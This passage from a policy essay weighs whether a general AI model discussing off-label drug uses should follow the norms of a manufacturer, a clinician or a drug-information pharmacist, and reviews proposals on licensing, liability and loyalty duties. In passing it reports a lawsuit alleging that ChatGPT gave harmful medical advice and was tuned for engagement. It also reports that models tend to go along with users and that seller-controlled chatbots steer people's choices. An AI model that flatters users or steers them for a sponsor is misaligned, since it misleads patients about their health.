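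The pharmacists' association ASHP also adopted a policy in 2026 that separates reckless or intentional falsehoods from good-faith clinical disagreement, according to Drug Topics' *ASHP Adopts New Policies Around Misinformation and Vaccine Access Gaps* (2026). A pharmacist could therefore disagree with a doctor who found PRINCIPLE persuasive without accusing the doctor of spreading misinformation. A doctor who told patients that no trial had found against ivermectin could not claim good-faith disagreement.

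The manufacturer has more freedom to speak here than it had with propranolol, because discouraging a use does not promote it. In February 2021 Merck, which sells ivermectin as Stromectol, said publicly that there was no meaningful evidence that the drug worked against COVID. Later trials largely supported Merck. But the company was developing its own COVID antiviral, molnupiravir, so it also had a commercial reason to discourage a cheap alternative. Readers need to know about a company's commercial interest whether it is promoting a use or warning against one.

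The librarian would provide the trials and a systematic review but would not say "don't take it". If the patient asked only for favorable studies, the librarian should find them and also point out the larger trials. The librarian could add that in 2021 a preprint server withdrew a widely cited favorable study from Egypt over concerns about the research. Sharing this is within the librarian's role because it is a fact about the source, and it might persuade the patient more than a disclaimer would.

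### If a doctor asks

If the violinist's doctor asks about propranolol instead, the manufacturer can give a more technical reply, but it still can't recommend the drug for this patient. With a doctor, the manufacturer may also share publications about the use without being asked.

The pharmacist would ask the doctor about the patient's lungs and other medicines, then suggest a dose or an alternative. Another doctor could be just as frank, but the violinist's own doctor would still be responsible for asking about asthma. The librarian could search more thoroughly but still would not recommend a treatment.

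A doctor asking about ivermectin might want the confidence intervals and dosing schedules, but those details don't make the evidence any more favorable. In both cases, the asker's profession affects how much detail is useful and who must check the patient's history, but not what the trials found.

### If the deployer sells the drug

Suppose a telehealth company sells propranolol for stage fright and puts a general model on its website, and the violinist asks the model the same question. The company earns money if she buys the tablets, so she should know this before she relies on a recommendation. She should also hear about therapy, even if the company doesn't offer it.

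A company may ask customers to tick a box if they have asthma. A customer who thinks she outgrew it years ago could honestly leave the box blank. A careful doctor would ask whether she had ever had it. A company that loses a sale whenever someone says yes has a financial reason not to ask so thoroughly, and disclosing that interest would not make up for the missing question.

The pharmacists' code applies directly to a pharmacist who works for the company, since pressure to approve sales is a working condition that can impair judgment. A librarian hired to choose the website's articles would face a similar conflict if the company wanted to leave out the case report about the violinist. The conflict is more serious with ivermectin, because the company could make a sale only if the customer ignored or never saw the best trials, and an honest doctor, pharmacist or librarian would make sure the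 customer knew about them.

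## Which role's norms should a general model follow?

A general model fits neither the manufacturer's role nor the clinician's. Its developer usually sells no drugs, so the main reason for restricting manufacturers doesn't apply to it. But the model can't examine anyone and has no license to lose, so it lacks much of what justifies a doctor's freedom to recommend off-label uses, such as trazodone for sleep. A drug-information pharmacist is a closer match, though stricter rules should apply whenever someone with a drug to sell controls the answers.

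Lawyers and doctors have written a good deal about how to regulate medical AI, but no known author has asked whether a general model should discuss unapproved uses as a manufacturer or a clinician would. This section's arguments about that choice therefore come from the reasons behind each set of rules, except where an author is named.

### Do the reasons behind the rules hold for a model?

A rule for one kind of speaker should extend to another only if the fact that justifies the rule is true of both speakers. The table applies this test to six facts.

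| Fact | Rule it justifies | Is it true of a general model? |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker profits when people take the drug** | Manufacturers may not promote unapproved uses. | No, unless a manufacturer or another seller pays for or controls the answers. |
| **Free promotion would remove a reason to run trials** | Manufacturers may not promote unapproved uses. | Only indirectly, because the developer would not run the trials. |
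| **The speaker examines the patient** | Clinicians may recommend unapproved uses. | No, though a model can ask questions and read records. |
| **The state has checked the speaker's competence and can revoke a license** | Clinicians may recommend unapproved uses. | No. |
| **An injured patient can sue the speaker for malpractice** | Clinicians may recommend unapproved uses. | Uncertain, because courts have not settled what duty a developer owes. |
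| **One statement reaches many people** | Manufacturers should answer public questions briefly and give details in private. | Yes, through many private conversations. |

A developer also has commercial interests. Winters, the former pastor who sued OpenAI after a pulmonary embolism, alleges that the company built ChatGPT to boost engagement by remembering users' details and tailoring its responses to them, according to FindLaw. A developer that wants engagement has an incentive to favor answers that please the user, whatever drug they concern, and a ban on promoting unapproved uses would do little to change that incentive.

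When a seller does control a model, telling users about the seller's interest may not protect them. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. People may be more careful with medicines than with virtual funds, but the result is a good reason to apply the speech restrictions on manufacturers, and not only a disclosure rule, to a chatbot that a drug seller controls.

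The argument about trials has some force even for an independent model. If a model told millions of people that a patented drug worked for an unapproved use, the manufacturer would gain sales without paying for a trial. But doctors, journals and compendia can legally create the same demand. A model that reported the strength of the evidence could even give the manufacturer a new reason to run a trial, because a good result would make the model's answers to all later users more favorable to the drug.

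A model can't examine a patient, which matters more for some questions than for others. It could ask the violinist whether she had ever had asthma, but it couldn't give her a breathing test. Robert Wachter, a doctor quoted in Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here* (2026), says when a patient mentions a headache, he replies "Tell me more about it". He says AI tools don't naturally do this, but he expects consumer tools will.

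The clearest difference between a model and a doctor is how many people each can reach. According to Alberta Doctors' Digest, OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or roughly 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medicines because of its answers.

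A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, who may have trained elsewhere and may disagree, but asking the same model again may well produce the same mistake. But a developer can correct a model's error for all its users at once, whereas no one could simultaneously correct the many doctors who prescribed encainide after heart attacks. A model's reach is therefore a strong reason for developers to monitor its answers and correct them quickly, and a weaker reason for the model to stay silent, because an omission reaches as many people as an error.

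### The case for manufacturer norms

Under manufacturer norms, a model would volunteer information only about approved uses. If a user asked about trazodone and sleep, it would report the evidence but give no opinion.

The case for following manufacturers' norms is that a speaker who can't examine anyone, and who may repeat one mistake to millions of people, should not go beyond what a regulator has checked. The best example in its favor is the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. A model that kept to the labeling in the 1980s would not have recommended them after a heart attack, as some doctors did.

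Lopez-Martinez, who proposed filtering a shopping assistant's answers so that they follow drug labels, comes closest to this position. Other authors want to regulate the model itself as a product. An article published by the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law center at Harvard, criticizes the FDA for leaving ChatGPT Health unregulated and warns that such chatbots are likely to miss illnesses. Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, wrote in September 2026 that a medical AI agent is still "a technology product sold for profit". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), he wants independent checks on companies' claims about such agents.

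These two arguments are about selling AI, and OpenAI sells access to ChatGPT, not trazodone. For OpenAI, the counterpart of the rule on unapproved uses would limit what the company may claim about ChatGPT, such as that it can choose a patient's treatment, but not what ChatGPT may say about trazodone.

The main objection to manufacturer norms is that approval is a poor guide to which answers are dangerous. A model that never mentioned amitriptyline for nerve pain, an off-label use, would withhold a standard treatment from everyone who asked about that condition. A model also can't examine patients, so even an approved sleeping pill it recommends could harm a man whose real problem is sleep apnea. This is a reason for care with personal recommendations of any drug, whether or not the FDA has approved the use.

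The example of the heart drugs doesn't justify keeping a model to the labeling, because a model could have avoided that mistake by grading the evidence. No trial had yet shown that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives, and the model could have said so. It could still have recommended amitriptyline.

Some of the manufacturer's duties are still worth adopting, especially the disclosures the FDA recommends. These disclosures help people who can't check a claim on their own, which includes most patients, whoever makes the claim.

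The R Street Institute, a think tank, would move the law in the opposite direction. It argues that AI health information deserves First Amendment protection, and it opposes licenses for health chatbots, which North Carolina has considered. It also praises an Arizona law that lets manufacturers truthfully promote unapproved uses, and notes that only Tennessee has passed a similar one. If other states followed, the gap between what manufacturers and clinicians may say would narrow. But R Street's argument is about what governments may forbid, so a developer would still have to decide what its model should say.

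### The case for clinician norms

Claudia Haupt, a law professor at Northeastern University, has developed the fullest argument for treating AI advice as professional advice. Patients consult doctors for knowledge they lack. The law protects patients from the risks of that imbalance through licensing, malpractice liability, informed consent, professional ethics and fiduciary duties, which require a professional to act carefully and loyally in the patient's interest. Haupt argues in *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* (2019) that regulators should start from this framework, because bad advice harms a patient in the same way whether a person or a machine gives it.

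Haupt assumed that human doctors would supervise most medical AI, at least at first, and she does not argue that a model should simply have a doctor's freedom. In *Artificial Professional Advice*, she says that machine-learning systems that advise patients directly pose the greatest challenge to the framework. She thinks a system that advises without supervision "ought to be subject to advance licensing". According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Haupts’ “AI-generated Medical Advice—GPT and Beyond” Published in JAMA*, she and Mason Marks, who has degrees in medicine and law, considered in a later JAMA article whether AI-generated medical advice needs new forms of regulation.

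Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon make a related argument about illegal drugs in an article published by the Petrie-Flom Center. A doctor may not prescribe heroin but may advise a patient who uses it on how to avoid an overdose. Etkin and Joralemon propose that AI systems follow the same principle, giving safety information without helping anyone obtain the drug. The principle extends easily to unapproved uses, where a doctor may lawfully both prescribe the drug and advise the patient. A model can't prescribe, but it could give the advice.

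The best reason to follow clinician norms is that patients need advice that fits them. A 70-year-old who takes blood pressure medicine gains little from a neutral summary of insomnia trials if no one tells him that trazodone could make him faint. Some patients also have no doctor to ask. Etkin and Joralemon point out that AI may give information to people who can't afford a specialist or are managing their medicines between appointments.

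The objection is that a model would gain a doctor's freedom without taking on the duties that come with it. One of Winters's lawyers says ChatGPT "acted like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility", according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke, makes the point more generally in a post quoted in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't."

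The law could make this mismatch worse. Another article from the Petrie-Flom Center reports Haupt's point that the First Amendment broadly protects people who give wrong medical advice outside a professional relationship. A developer could therefore claim the freedom to recommend drugs as a doctor does, then claim the protection from malpractice suits that amateurs have if a recommendation went wrong.

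Users may also give a model's recommendation more weight than it deserves. Etkin and Joralemon identify four features that distinguish AI advice from advice on a medical website. AI advice responds to the user's situation, so it looks like personal medical counsel. Models tend to go along with what users ask, even when the request makes no sense. The conversational format encourages users to question the reasoning, and patients tend to resist when a doctor later corrects advice they drew out themselves. In one experiment, people could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers and trusted both about equally.

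A developer could adopt some of a doctor's duties without any new law. It could train its model to ask about other medicines, explain risks and alternatives, and say when a person needs an examination. But patients would then depend on the developer's goodwill alone, unlike a doctor's patients.

### Could a license supply the missing duties?

Several groups want to license medical AI much as states license clinicians. Bressman, Shachar and Stern argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025) that the FDA's device rules suit narrow tools better than generative models. One reason is that a general model has no fixed list of uses (Dattani, *From Software to Practitioner*, 2025).

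Under their proposal, a model would pass national board examinations and then complete a supervised "residency" at an accredited health system. A board would license it for defined functions and patient groups, retest it every year, and suspend its license if necessary. A public database would list disciplined models. According to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for higher-risk functions. Developers would become liable as a model gained autonomy in lower-risk ones.

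Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed something similar in JAMA in April 2026. They would require a model to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. After a supervised period, it might receive a license to take histories and recommend next steps in a particular clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician. Bergman says in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", meaning it depends on how and where someone uses the model.

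His point shows why these licenses fit a clinic's product better than a general assistant. Patients can learn something useful from a license that covers a defined scope in a known setting. A general assistant has no defined scope or known setting, and its users may ask about trazodone between questions about recipes. The examinations would also add little, since the UK study by Bean and colleagues found that a model's knowledge did not reliably reach its users. The supervised period with real patients is the more valuable part of both proposals.

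Haupt argues that a board's threat of discipline encourages doctors to follow professional standards but is unlikely to change a model's behavior. She considers disciplining the programmers instead, but thinks this works less well the more independently a model operates. Her objection is weaker if the board can suspend the model itself, because suspension protects patients from a faulty system and gives the developer a strong reason to repair it.

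Doctors are divided over licensing AI. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the proposal by Bressman and colleagues a "clever thought experiment" but say that responsibility for a model's errors remains "a thorny question". The American Medical Association has adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). Sharfstein objects that an AI agent can affect more people in a day than any licensed clinician. Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies are lobbying for a single national license to avoid separate rules in every state.

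The most detailed bill would not cover the typical question about an unapproved use. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is model legislation from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. It would license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI. But AI that only provides information would never need a license. AI that analyzes a person's data and suggests treatments, but leaves the decision to them, would not need one for preventive care or for chronic and non-critical conditions.

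Long-term insomnia would normally be in that exempt group. Without a license, a general model could use everything the 70-year-old had told it to suggest trazodone to him. The bill's duty of loyalty to the patient applies only to companies licensed for more autonomous services, so the developer would not owe him that duty. The bill's ban on advertising during a clinical encounter also applies only to licensed companies.

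The bill's check on competence has a gap even for services that need a license. If the state doesn't decide on a complete application within 90 days, the company automatically receives a temporary license once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. Earlier versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 did not pass, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from the labor union AFT, say the bill would weaken patient protections.

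### Could supervision or liability do it?

Supervision would give a patient someone who can examine him and take responsibility for the advice. Under draft legislation that Utah published on November 24, 2026, supervision would require a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the company would be accountable as a provider and could not use the law to shield itself from malpractice claims.

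Review of this kind is practical for prescriptions but not for every answer from a general assistant. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in Utah's existing pilot with Doctronic, a licensed practitioner still authorized every renewal request as of November. If each of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health asked one question a week, and a clinician spent one minute reviewing each answer, the reviews would occupy about 96,000 clinicians working 40 hours a week.

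A simpler option is to involve the patient's own doctor. Etkin and Joralemon recommend that clinicians routinely ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice about medicines or symptoms. A model could give the user a short summary to take to the appointment, listing the studies it relied on and the questions it could not settle. This would not help people who never see a doctor, but most people who want trazodone need a prescription anyway.

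Holding AI developers liable would get some injured patients compensated and give developers a reason to be careful. Their liability could also cover direct advice to patients more easily than a drug manufacturer's ordinarily does. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor usually has no separate duty to warn the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue that an AI developer can't rely on this doctrine when its model advises patients directly, because no doctor is acting as intermediary. They add that courts have not settled which legal theory should apply instead.

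Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar whom Haupt cites, would hold the maker of a device that offers diagnoses to the standard of the physician the device replaces. This standard is sensible for a product that does a doctor's job, but too demanding for a model that explains what a trial found. Such a model is acting like a publisher, and publishers don't have to examine their readers.

Liability also gives developers a reason to limit what their models say. Users injured by bad advice can sue, but they rarely find out when a model fails to mention a useful treatment. Unlike a doctor, a developer with no duty to treat the user would be at risk only for what its model said, so it could lower that risk by making the model say less. R Street warns that companies may stop offering personal medical answers if they are liable for every harmful action users take. That outcome would resemble manufacturer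 norms, even though none of the reasons for those norms would apply.

A duty of loyalty would suit a general assistant better than a license or routine supervision, because it requires neither an examination nor a fixed list of uses. It would forbid a developer to favor a sponsor's drug over a better one. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed duties of this kind for technology companies that he calls "information fiduciaries". Haupt thinks that an AI giving professional advice should owe the same duties as professionals. The Cicero bill forbids a licensed company to steer patients toward an affiliated manufacturer unless patients benefit, and legislators could extend that provision to unlicensed assistants. A model that meets this duty could still be wrong, so the duty would complement liability for careless advice but not replace it.

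### The case for a third role

A drug-information pharmacist's work resembles what a general model can do. The pharmacist can grade the evidence, ask about the patient's history and recommend an option without a physical examination, and should have no stake in which drug the patient takes.

No known author has proposed this role for a general model. Authors who look for a role below the doctor's usually choose a supervised one. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* compares medical AI with nurse practitioners and considers placing it under direct physician oversight. Bressman and colleagues draw on the rules for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Those comparisons suit systems that treat patients, but most users of a general model want help understanding a treatment.

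The medical librarian's role would be safer in one respect, because a librarian never recommends anything. But Haupt observes that patients with plenty of information still need someone to interpret it and apply it to their own problem, which a librarian is not allowed to do.

Both alternatives face the objection that informing and recommending are hard to separate in conversation. Haupt contrasts a medical website, which may list several possibilities, with a voice assistant, whose first answer a listener may take as the correct one. A model that answers a question about insomnia with "many doctors prescribe trazodone" has stated a fact, but a tired user may hear a recommendation. According to an opinion piece summarized in CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, the distinction becomes harder to maintain as AI systems evaluate individual circumstances. Medical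 Economics reports that the American Medical Association has told Congress that a chatbot can move from casual conversation to something close to therapy within one session, and that a disclaimer should not be enough to avoid regulatory review.

The blurred line between information and advice is a serious problem for the librarian's role, which depends on keeping them apart, but less serious for the pharmacist's, which includes both. A model in the pharmacist's role doesn't have to decide whether a sentence counts as advice, but it does have to notice when the right answer depends on facts about the user and ask for them. For example, it can explain how trazodone works without any personal details, but it needs them to answer whether the drug would help the user.

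The pharmacist's role also has a limit, because it assumes that someone else will decide whether to prescribe. That assumption fails if a user has a relative's leftover trazodone and asks how much to take tonight, since no doctor will see him first. The model should still ask about his other medicines and warn him about fainting, but it has much less reason to suggest a dose. It should urge him to call a pharmacist before he takes anything.

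A model that followed a pharmacist's norms would still lack a pharmacist's license and legal duties. This matters less than it would if the model followed a doctor's norms, because the model would claim less freedom, but a user who relied on a wrong answer could still struggle to hold anyone responsible.

### Should the norms change with the deployment?

The facts in the table vary between products built on the same model, so the norms should vary too. For example, a hospital tool has clinicians who can examine the patient, while a telehealth company's chatbot is run by a seller. Sharfstein also emphasizes the conditions of use. In his example, a patient may come to trust an AI agent that adjusts blood pressure medicine on a physician's recommendation. He distinguishes this from offering the same technology broadly, outside any relationship with a physician.

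Deployers might choose whichever role restricted them least. A company that sold trazodone online could call its chatbot a "sleep doctor" and claim a clinician's freedom to recommend the drug. Many deployers already use such titles. *Generative AI’s healthcare professional role creep* found more than 1,000 customized versions of ChatGPT for health in OpenAI's public store, which users had opened more than 360,000 conversations with in total. Over half had a health professional's title in their name or description.

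Other companies choose a modest label for the same reason. Sara Gerke, the law professor who questioned Utah's pilot, told Law360 that many chatbots marketed as "wellness" products might fall outside FDA oversight. A seller could use a modest label to avoid regulation while promoting the product under a more impressive one to win customers' trust.

Developers and regulators can prevent most of this by basing the norms on facts about the deployment rather than on the model's title. A deployer that wanted its model to recommend doses would have to supply what justifies a clinician's freedom, such as a licensed reviewer who assesses each patient and accepts responsibility. A hospital could have its model give more technical answers if it verified that its users were clinicians. A company selling a drug would remain under the seller's restrictions even if it hired a doctor to write the chatbot's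 instructions. Any deployer could adopt stricter norms, as long as its model didn't present a partial answer as complete.

Utah's draft already works partly this way. It classifies a system by what the system does before a clinician decides, so calling a product an "assistant" would not put it in the draft's "assistive" category. But the definitions of the draft's three categories do not depend on who profits from the answer. For advice about unapproved uses, who profits matters as much as whether a clinician reviews the answer.

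A developer would also need to know who is behind each deployment. It can require customers to declare whether they sell drugs or take money from companies that do, and check the instructions they write. A customer that lied about its funding and wrote careful instructions could still pass for an independent adviser. The developer might find out only if it compared the deployment's answers with its own assistant's and noticed that the deployment's answers favored one drug.
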